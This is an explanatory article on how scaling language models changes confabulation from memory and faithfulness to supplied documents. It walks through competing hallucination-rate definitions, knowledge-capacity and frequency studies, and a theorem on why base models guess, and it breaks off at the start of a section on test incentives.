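# How scaling changes hallucination and faithfulness to supplied text in language models

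## Two kinds of false answer, and how they are counted

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one small piece at a time. Its sentences are fluent whether or not they are true, and researchers usually call the false ones hallucinations. The word covers two kinds of failure. A model may answer from what it stored during training and get the fact wrong, or it may be given a text, such as a contract or a page of search results, and contradict it. Developers have improved models partly by making them larger and training them on more data, and researchers disagree about how this affects each failure. They disagree partly about how models behave, but a good deal of the dispute is about which answers to count as errors and what total to divide them by.

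### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with prediction. Developers collect a body of text that, according to *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), typically runs to hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really comes next gets more probability. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the quantity that the procedure minimises, which for a single text is

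$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}; \theta)$$

where x_i is the token at position i, x_{<i} is everything before it, and θ stands for the parameters. A model that gave the real next token a probability of one half incurs a penalty of 0.69 at that position. At a probability of one in a hundred the penalty is 4.6.

Texts that contain the fragment "Albert Einstein was born in" mostly continue with "Ulm" or "Germany", so a model lowers its penalty by giving those tokens a high probability, which stores the fact in its parameters. Training does not label sentences as true or false, a point central to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). Facts that appear thousands of times leave a much stronger trace than the very many facts that appear rarely, which researchers call the long tail. To write, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs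 the model again on the longer text.

This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes two further steps that turn it into an instruct model. Developers first train it, by the same next-token method, on instructions paired with good responses. Then people rank sample answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Many recent models go through another round of reinforcement learning. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that this round trains them to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Developers call this reasoning, or "thinking". These later stages also affect how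 readily a model declines to answer or replies that it does not know, which researchers call abstention.

### Memory and supplied text

In the formula above, a fact can come from θ or from x_{<i}. The knowledge stored in θ is the model's parametric knowledge, or memory. The context, x_{<i}, is the text already present when the model makes its next prediction, such as instructions, documents, search results and earlier turns of a conversation. If a user asks where Einstein was born and supplies nothing else, the answer has to come from memory. If the user pastes a biography above the question, both memory and context affect the probability of every token. A model's prior is what it expects from training, before the supplied text has any effect, and it still influences predictions once text is supplied.

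Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's answer comes from the supplied text and how much from memory in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*. They gave nine models between 2 and 50 short sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked for an account of the topic "with this information". Once the context reached 30 sentences, about two thirds of the statements in the replies followed from it, and the researchers attributed the rest to memory. GPT-4o, given four sentences about the Boeing 717, repeated them and added that the aircraft seats up to 117 passengers, which none of the four sentences mentioned. Such additions were often harmless because text and memory agreed in this experiment, but they become a problem when the two disagree.

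### One question, two standards

A confabulation is a false statement that a model produces from memory and presents as fact. For example, a model asked where Einstein was born, with no document supplied, might answer "Altenfurt am See", an invented town, instead of Ulm.

Now suppose the user supplies a document with the sentence "Albert Einstein was born in France" and asks where, according to the document, he was born. A model that answers "Germany" has the right country and has misreported the document. The failure is one of context-faithfulness, which is how far an answer agrees with the supplied text and adds nothing that contradicts it. Possible answers sort like this:

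| Answer | Judged by the document | Judged by the world |
|---|---|---|
| France | right | wrong |
| Germany | wrong | right |
| Italy | wrong | wrong |

Researchers call such a clash between text and memory a knowledge conflict. They usually create one by altering a true document until it contains a falsehood, and they call the result a counterfactual context. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and classes the answer "Paris" as a hallucination. An example in *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the harm more clearly. A user asks for a summary of a student's work that describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. The summary places him in ancient China instead, so a teacher who relied on it would not find the student's mistake.

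Unfaithful answers can also be false. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 a text in which Elon Musk was the chief executive of Twitter, which was correct when they wrote. The model's training data stopped in 2021, and it answered "Jack Dorsey", which contradicted the text and was no longer true. They also tested contexts that do not contain the answer. The model answered "yes" when asked whether Bill Gates founded Microsoft, although the text said only that he was born in Seattle. Zhou and colleagues wanted "I don't know", because the question was about what the text supports. Many tests of answering from supplied text adopt this standard, which is stricter than requiring only that answers not contradict the text.

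Papers define these errors differently. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses the same distinction as the table: a faithfulness error departs from the source whether or not it is true, and a factuality error is false whatever the source contains. Bang and colleagues count an error from memory as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the training data. Under their definition, a model whose data ends in 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but has not hallucinated. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) argues that the split between faithfulness and factuality confuses where an error comes from with the standard used to judge it. This objection is fair, since the answer "Germany" is unfaithful to the document but comes from accurate memory. A false answer from memory may likewise come from a gap in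 what the model stored, or from a recall failure, in which the model demonstrably has the fact but still gets it wrong.

A model that outscores another on one standard can score lower on the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on hard factual questions without tools and, separately, on long answers that had to rest entirely on a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57% on the factual questions and 36% on the document-based answers, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% and 62%. The two tests have different scales, so the gap between one model's two scores means little, but the ranking of the two models reverses from one test to the other.

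### What "bigger" means

Scaling means increasing the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The three usually rise together, because a larger model uses more compute per token and developers tend to train it on more tokens. Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance on a task gets worse as models grow, and U-shaped scaling when performance falls at first and then recovers in still larger models.

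Even the parameter count is ambiguous. Many current models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network runs for each token. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters in total and 5.1 billion active at a time. The smaller gpt-oss model has 21 billion in total and 3.6 billion active. The larger model is more than five times as big by total parameters, but about 1.4 times as big by active parameters.

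Comparisons between companies' products add a worse problem, because the products differ in more than size. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 impossible programming requests, such as requests to use a software package that does not exist, and counted how often the models wrote code anyway. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, did so on 53% of requests. Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion, did so on 37%, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill, also with 32 billion, on 68%. Differences in training moved the result by 31 points between two models of the same size, so the first two results don't establish that larger models do worse.

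Comparing models within one family removes much of this noise, because they come from the same developer, are trained on similar data with similar methods, and differ mainly in size. Dasu and colleagues call the two gpt-oss models their "cleanest comparison", and both wrote ungrounded code on 46% of the requests. The Olmo 3 family, whose training *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes, has models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and at each size one shared model branches into an instruct version and a reasoning version. A researcher can therefore hold size fixed and vary the later training, or hold the later training fixed and vary size. This is rarely possible for the leading commercial models, because their makers seldom publish parameter counts, and a name like "mini" is often the only clue to a model's size.

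### Three fractions with one name

Suppose a researcher asks two models that differ only in size the same 1,000 factual questions, without supplying any document. The small model gets 200 right and 300 wrong, and declines to answer 500. The large model gets 600 right and 300 wrong, and declines to answer 100.

| Measure | How to compute it | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 20% | 60% |
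| Abstention | declined ÷ all questions | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong share of all questions | wrong ÷ all questions | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong share of attempts | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 60% | 33.3% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 37.5% | 75% |

The large model's accuracy is three times the small model's, but both give the same number of false answers, so a user who asks either model a random question from the list has a 30% chance of getting a false answer. A user who has already received an answer has more reason to believe the large model, because a third of its answers are false, compared with three fifths of the small model's. The hallucination rate doubles because the small model gave false answers to 300 of the 800 questions it failed to get right, while the large model gave false answers to 300 of 400.

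The hallucination rate in the last row could double even if the large model were no more likely to give a wrong answer where the small one declined. If the large model had learned the answers to 400 of the questions that the small one declined, and the two responded identically to the other 600, the large model would have 600 right, 300 wrong and 100 declined. These are the figures in the table, and they would include no wrong answers to questions that the small model declined.

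But the same totals can arise in another way. The large model might have learned all 300 answers that the small one got wrong and 100 of the ones it declined, then started guessing on 300 of the remaining 400. That would be a real change for the worse. Only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish the two cases.

Published work uses "hallucination rate" for all three fractions in the lower half of the table. OpenAI uses it for wrong answers divided by all questions. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted answers, and *KGHaluBench* (2026) also excludes abstentions from the denominator of one of its two rates. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) divide by everything the model did not get right, including partly correct answers. If the reference answer is 24.8, for example, "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. The term is best kept for this last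 fraction, as in the table, unless a source defines it otherwise.

The measures also disagree in real model families. Bang and colleagues asked three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, about 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia. They reported accuracy, refusals and the share of attempted answers that were wrong. The other two rows are calculated from those figures.

| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
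|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.7% | 30.1% | 31.6% |
| Abstention | 83.1% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| Wrong share of all questions | 8.2% | 17.9% | 11.6% |
| Wrong share of attempts | 48.4% | 37.3% | 26.8% |
| Hallucination rate | 9.0% | 25.6% | 17.0% |

From the smallest to the largest model, the share of attempted answers that are wrong falls by almost half, while the hallucination rate almost doubles. The middle model has the highest hallucination rate of the three, so whether the rate rises or falls with size depends on which sizes a study includes.

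OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 closely resemble the invented pair. On the memory questions that Cheng and colleagues used, accuracy rose from 16% in the mini model to 56% in the full one, and abstention fell from 68% to 13%. If every response that was neither correct nor an abstention counts as wrong, the hallucination rate rose from about 20% to 70%, while the share of attempted answers that were wrong fell from 50% to 36%. The researchers deliberately made the set hard by keeping only questions that five other models all failed, and an easier set would have produced different rates for both models.

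A model can also have a low hallucination rate while knowing very little. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, 8%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test that Jackson and colleagues designed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but a hallucination rate near 57%. That rate is inferred from its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly.

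We therefore can't say whether larger models hallucinate more without specifying the denominator and whether the model was working from memory or from a supplied text. Even with both specified, four views remain. One is that larger models confabulate less because they have stored more facts, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) ties factual recall to model size and how often the topic appears. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that confident guessing persists even in the strongest models because most tests reward a lucky guess and give nothing for "I don't know". For supplied text, Li and colleagues found that larger models more often replace a document's content with what they remember. Zhou and colleagues, however, found larger models more willing to give up a memorised answer when the supplied text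 contradicts it.

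## The view that larger models confabulate less because they know more

Many researchers attribute confabulation mostly to missing knowledge, because a model usually gives the right answer when it has stored it, and can produce a plausible but wrong town, date or name when it hasn't. A model with more parameters stores more facts, so it lacks the answer to fewer questions and makes fewer errors, even without training aimed at reducing them.

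### How much a parameter can hold

Outsiders rarely know which facts a model's training data contained, or how often each appeared. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) avoided this problem by training models from scratch on only short biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, which makes the information easy to count in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A city drawn from a list of 200 carries log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, and a date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries 16 bits. The five attributes total about 47 bits per person.

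Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of very different sizes and shapes stored close to 2 bits per parameter once each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, but 1 bit per parameter after only 100 appearances. At the higher rate, a 7-billion-parameter model holds 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined. Storage depended on total size. A mixture-of-experts model that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model with the same total.

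Real training text is messy, and junk can reduce how much a model stores from the useful parts. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven parts of junk to each part of useful text, models stored 20 times less about people described 100 times in the training text than they did without the junk. Putting a source name such as wikipedia.org in front of the useful passages reduced the loss to a factor of two.

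Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, tested how many real facts models could memorize, using mostly a table of company records. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn while still recalling at least 95% of them, and found that capacity grew linearly with model size. From this trend, they estimated that storing all of Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts, would take roughly a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. That is a large extrapolation, because a trillion parameters is about 2,000 times the size of their largest model. Models with a trillion parameters now exist, but the 100 passes are harder to achieve because developers usually go through most of their text only once or a few times and depend on facts recurring within it.

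Lu and colleagues also found that training on new facts can erase old ones. A model trained only on company longitudes recalled 20.9% of them. After further training on book authors, it recalled none of the longitudes. A rare fact that appears only early in training may disappear in the same way.

### Common facts first

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) established the link between frequency and recall before these capacity estimates were made. For thousands of quiz questions, it counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

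People who were given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on those that had had few, which is good evidence that the model's knowledge came from the documents.

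Early studies suggested that scaling would help little with rare facts. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy rose by a steady amount each time its size was multiplied by a given factor, but so slowly that matching human performance would take 10¹⁸ parameters. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵, a thousand times fewer, so the estimate is unreliable. Mallen et al. (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, concluded that scaling mainly improved memory for popular facts and did not appreciably help with rare ones.

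Models have since learned many more obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) recounts asking successive models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest run by students at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from 2023, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from successive years. Knowledge replaced confabulation on the same question, but the developers don't publish the models' sizes, so the anecdote can't show that size was the reason.

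Li's main experiment tested 93 open models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The models answered up to 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as the founding year of a minor museum or the field of a little-cited computer scientist. The logarithm of model size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active ones, as Allen-Zhu and Li's storage results would suggest. After controlling for size, Li found no detectable effect of release date. Newer training methods have greatly improved small models' reasoning but apparently not their ability to store facts.

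The 91% partly reflects how Li chose the questions. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which favours questions on which accuracy rises with ability. This filter did not select for age, so it affects the result on release dates less.

### Signal and noise

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Matthew Smith and four colleagues put size and frequency into a single formula. They start from an idea about how a network can store more concepts than it seems to have room for. At any moment the internal state of a model is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Each concept has its own direction in this space. When the network retrieves concept i, the result is

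$$r_i = \langle v_i, v_i \rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle$$

where v_i is the direction for concept i and the angle brackets measure how much two directions overlap. The first term is the concept's own signal. The sum is interference from all the other concepts, and it vanishes if every direction is perpendicular to v_i. But a space with N dimensions has room for only N mutually perpendicular directions, and a model stores far more concepts than that. Their directions therefore overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition.

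Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 1% for 10,000 dimensions and 0.5% for 40,000. A larger model has more dimensions, so this overlap creates less noise. A concept that comes up often in training has a stronger signal. On this account, a model recalls a concept when the concept's signal rises above the noise, so as models get smaller and the noise grows, they lose the rarest concepts first.

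Smith's team assume that the signal grows as some power of a concept's frequency, and the usable number of dimensions as some power of the parameter count. The ratio of signal to noise is then one power multiplied by another, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log(\text{signal}/\text{noise}) = a \log P + b \log S + c$$

Here P is the parameter count, S is the amount of published work on the topic (a proxy for frequency), and a, b and c are constants. To get a score between 0 and 1, the researchers pass a sum of this form through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to 0 when z is very negative, 0.5 when z is zero and close to 1 when z is large and positive. They acknowledge that the theory motivates this formula but does not prove it. The powers are assumptions, and the researchers chose the logistic function because it is convenient and bounded. Another theory of memory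 could lead to the same curve.

### Checking 8,913 references

Smith's team needed facts that software could check, so they used academic references. They asked 38 models (counting some variants separately) for ten references on each of 24 topics. The broadest topic, energy, has 8.6 million works in the open catalogue OpenAlex, and the narrowest, school dropout prevention in rural areas, has 32.

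An automated service called SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, journal and identifier with public records. Fields that matched the record added to the reference's score, and fields that contradicted it subtracted from the score. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and year, the wrong journal and no identifier scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) ÷ 0.75 = 0.6 under the study's weights. Another language model judged relevance, and an off-topic reference lost its whole score.

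Smith co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in its reputation. The other four researchers checked the service against human judgement and left Smith's ratings out of the results. The service matched the human raters in 94% of 301 ratings and never marked a fabricated reference as real. In every mistake, it failed to confirm a real paper whose citation contained at least one error. If the scores are biased, they are therefore probably a little too low. The team has also published the references from the open models so that others can recheck them.

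They fitted the formula to 16 dense models, in which every parameter runs for every token, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

P has to be in billions. With the raw parameter count, even the smallest model would score above 0.99 on every topic, and it actually averaged 0.08. For a model with 405 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, the sum is 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, and σ(1.47) is 0.81. The same calculation gives these predicted scores:

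| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

A tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.48 to the sum, while a tenfold increase in published work on a topic adds 0.46. Matching the gain from a tenfold larger model would require more than 1,600 times as much published work on the topic.

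The two variables account for 60% of the variation across 384 combinations of model and topic, and size alone accounts for 42%. Differences in training explain part of the rest. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 averaged 0.61 and 0.45, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.32, ahead of Gemma 3 with 27 billion at 0.22. Within a single family, size explains 74% to 94% of the variation in average scores, but each family has only three to six models, so a straight line would fit fairly well in any case.

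### From templates to real papers

The kinds of errors change as models grow. The smallest models have almost nothing to recall, so they fill in a template. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters produced 215 references, of which the researchers could verify 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with various publication years. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters used 62 surnames for its first authors, and the name Smith appeared in all 24 topics.

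In the middle of the curve, the quality of references improves steadily with model size, and many errors become partial, such as a real paper cited with the wrong journal or co-author. SourceVerify fully confirmed 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. The share it could not confirm at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%.

The formula predicts that gains will level off among the largest models, because a large enough model has already stored most of what there is to recall. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 had not reached that ceiling, if there is one. Their scores all fell between 0.76 and 0.81, which suggests a limit, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.85.

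Larger models also recall work that is less well known. Among the references that models got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. This seems to conflict with Mallen et al.'s earlier finding that scaling barely improves recall of little-known facts. But a paper with 806 citations is still well known by academic standards, and the largest Llama model was far from recalling the most obscure papers. The researchers also excluded papers they could not match in OpenAlex, which were probably more obscure.

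DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on a rare topic, school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith's team calculate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. This estimate is rough. The coefficients as printed give about 33 trillion, and moving the first coefficient by one standard error, with the others fixed, gives anything from 18 to 65 trillion. The model's score on the rare topic was also well below the 0.56 that the formula predicts, so the true figure could be higher still.

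A score of 0.90 would also be hard to interpret on a topic with 32 works, because a list of ten references would cover almost a third of the catalogue. The published count measures both how often a topic comes up and how many papers exist to be recalled, and the formula can't separate the two. A model may do badly on a narrow topic because the topic's signal is weak or because there are few papers to find.

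References are also an unusual kind of fact, because they have a fixed format and well-known ones recur in thousands of bibliographies. The researchers did not test whether the same curve fits dates, quantities or events. But accuracy on Li's questions, many of them about founding years and places, also rises with the logarithm of size, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to references. Neither test distinguishes missing knowledge from a failure to recall it.

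### Setting the frequency by hand

Smith's team observed models that others had trained. Larger models often also have better training data, and popular topics differ from obscure ones in more than frequency. The team notes that a causal test would require varying frequency and size separately during training. Other groups have done this with smaller models and invented facts.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Recall jumped once biographies made up a large enough share of the text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the share was 30%, but about 80% of the facts at 40%. Below that threshold, more training helped little. At a share of 20%, a model with 70 million parameters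 was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of the facts.

This is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models reached full capacity after 1,000 exposures, because those models had nothing else to learn. Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, with limited capacity going to whatever reduces prediction error the most. In a small model, general patterns of web text use all the capacity, even if the biographies would have fitted on their own. As the model grows, each further pattern reduces error by less, until at some size storing the biographies reduces it more than learning another pattern would. The facts a model stores therefore depend on what else is in the training data.

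Larger models could learn facts that appeared less often in the training data. The minimum frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, so ten times the parameters lowered it about 14-fold. Gu and colleagues found a broadly similar trend in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on a set of 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency, though the slope differed between families.

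The factor of 14 is much smaller than the 1,600 from the references because the two measure different things. Gu and colleagues controlled how often a particular fact appeared, while Smith's team counted works on a topic. A topic with ten times as many works mostly has more papers to remember, and each is mentioned far less than ten times as often. The 1,600 is therefore a poor guide to how many extra repetitions of a fact would make up for a smaller model. The controlled experiment is better evidence, even though its models were small and its facts artificial.

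Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, planted 2,048 invented facts in training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They varied the number of exposures from none to 1,000 in each language. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of exposures, so each further repetition helped less. Repetition in another language hardly helped. In a model with 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic, a mention in one language counted for 0.9% as much as a mention in the language of the question. In a bilingual model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. Size helped, but at these scales a fact that is common in English training text can still be effectively rare for someone who asks in Arabic.

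The effect of frequency also differs between models. One experiment in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained existing models further on sentences about a set of people. The total per person stayed at 40, and only how often each person appeared with one institution or another changed. In all nine runs, the models came to prefer the institution they had seen more often. The average effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral as in Llama.

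Studies of open models with public training data mostly agree. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's estimated frequency strongly predicted whether OLMo recalled it, and more strongly as training went on. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examines how three models represent relations, such as that between a country and its currency. The models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far fewer joint mentions of subject and answer than the model with 1 billion before they represented a relation in a simple and regular way. Three models are too few to settle how the number of mentions needed changes with size.

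However, frequency alone does not determine which facts a model retains. *LMEnt* (2025) describes models that forgot some facts mentioned more than 1,000 times and learned some mentioned fewer than ten times. When a fact appeared in training may also have mattered, which fits the overwriting that Lu and colleagues observed.

### Facts that a model never saw

If missing knowledge causes confabulation, a large enough model should make almost no errors about facts in its training data. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, tested this by training models of up to 1.6 billion parameters only on structured facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. They gave a trained model the subject and relation, let it complete the object, and counted an error whenever the completion matched none of the correct objects.

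For a fixed set of facts, larger models that trained for longer made fewer errors. On the smallest set, which had more than six million facts, the best model still made errors on about 5% of the facts it had seen, or 1.5% when it always gave its most probable answer. Reaching 5% took a model about ten times larger than the standard recipe for efficient training recommends, and at least 20 passes through the data. For models of the same size, errors increased as the set of facts grew. Adding data can therefore counteract the benefit of a larger model if the new data consists mostly of new facts. The effect is probably weaker in ordinary text, where facts recur.

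No model had an error rate below 50% on facts outside the training data. Some of those facts could be guessed from others, but most, like the track names on an album, could not. Extra capacity doesn't help with a fact that was never in the training text. It can at most reduce the share of questions whose answers were in the text but which the model failed to retain.

The models in this experiment always had to complete the fact. Smith's team imposed almost the same condition by asking for ten references and forbidding commentary. A model that could recall only four real papers on rural school dropout had to invent six more or disobey the prompt. Across 912 combinations of model and topic, the researchers recorded one refusal, from GPT-5 Nano on biometric voter registration. Their scores are good evidence that larger models can cite more real papers, but they don't measure how many false ones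 the same models would produce if allowed to list fewer than ten.

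## The view that guessing survives because it is rewarded

Missing knowledge can't fully explain confabulation, because a model that lacks a fact can still decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute the rest to incentives. They argue that text prediction produces base models that fill gaps with plausible inventions, and that later training fails to stop this because developers compare models mainly on tests where a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes some of the models they tested.

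### Writing is harder than judging

The argument starts with a theorem about base models that relates writing a true statement to judging whether a given statement is true. Of all the plausible statements on some subject, V are valid, counting "I don't know", and E are false. Half the statements in the judging test are valid, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are false, picked at random.

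Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E and to reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{writing error} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{judging error} \;-\; \frac{V}{E} \;-\; \delta$$

The writing error is the probability that the model's output is false, and the judging error is the share of test items that the rule gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to accepted statements and their share of the training text.

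The factor of two comes from the two ways the rule can misjudge a statement. A false statement that the rule accepts makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice that share. A valid statement that the rule rejects has a low probability under the model, and all such statements together get at most V/E. A calibrated model must give all rejected statements, valid and false, the same total probability as they have in the training text, so the false ones get whatever is left after the valid ones.

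Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training data. One of 365 dates is right and 364 are wrong, and with no information to separate them, the model gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The rule therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. Since the rule accepts nothing, δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.725%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 99.726% of the time, so the bound is almost exact here.

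For the 2025 OpenAI preprint, researchers asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Other misjudgements occur because the model is too simple to capture the pattern. Common language models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", which doesn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If sentences about men and women are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Better designs have removed this kind of error, but no design lets a model infer one person's birthday from other people's.

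### Facts that appear once

A further theorem estimates how many such gaps a model will have. If s is the share of N training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and each question has E possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{writing error} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many facts the data missed, even though a model may well memorise the ones it saw once. This idea goes back to Alan Turing, and Kalai and colleagues use it in their proof. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 are the only specimen of their species, about one in five of the next butterflies should belong to a new species. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be missing from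 the data, and a calibrated base model will invent dates for them. Country capitals appear over and over, so s, the share of facts that appear once, is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

The guaranteed error rate approaches 20% only as the amount of data becomes very large. With 364 wrong dates per person, the formula guarantees an error rate of only about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion. The theorem also assumes that facts are independent and that users ask about them as often as the training text mentions them, which is unrealistic.

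Model size does not appear in the formula. A larger model can come closer to the minimum by retaining more of its training data, but it can't go below it while staying calibrated. More data lowers the minimum only if it repeats facts more than it introduces new ones. Kalai and colleagues expect few academic references to appear only once, because authors publicise their work, yet models have often invented references. They suggest that the cause here is the model itself, because a network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That agrees with the evidence that larger models cite more real papers.

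### A model that abstains escapes the bound

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. Suppose the training text gives a person's birthday 80% of the time and "I don't know" 20% of the time. The model puts all its probability on a reply that makes up 20% of the text, so δ is 0.8. It rejects the right date, which makes up 40% of the judging test. The lower bound on its error rate is then 2 × 0.4 − 2/364 − 0.8, which is below zero, so the theorem doesn't require the model to make any errors.

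Prediction training doesn't produce such a model, because it pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements it accepts, scaling that probability down would reduce its prediction penalty. Adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough either, since the theorem already covers text that contains such replies. But later training can make δ large, and Kalai and colleagues think that a well-trained assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense. In its summary of the work, OpenAI therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. It also rejects the hope that accuracy will eventually reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, however large the model is.

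The theorem explains why base models confabulate, but not why assistants still do after several further stages of training. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers test assistants.

### What a guess is worth

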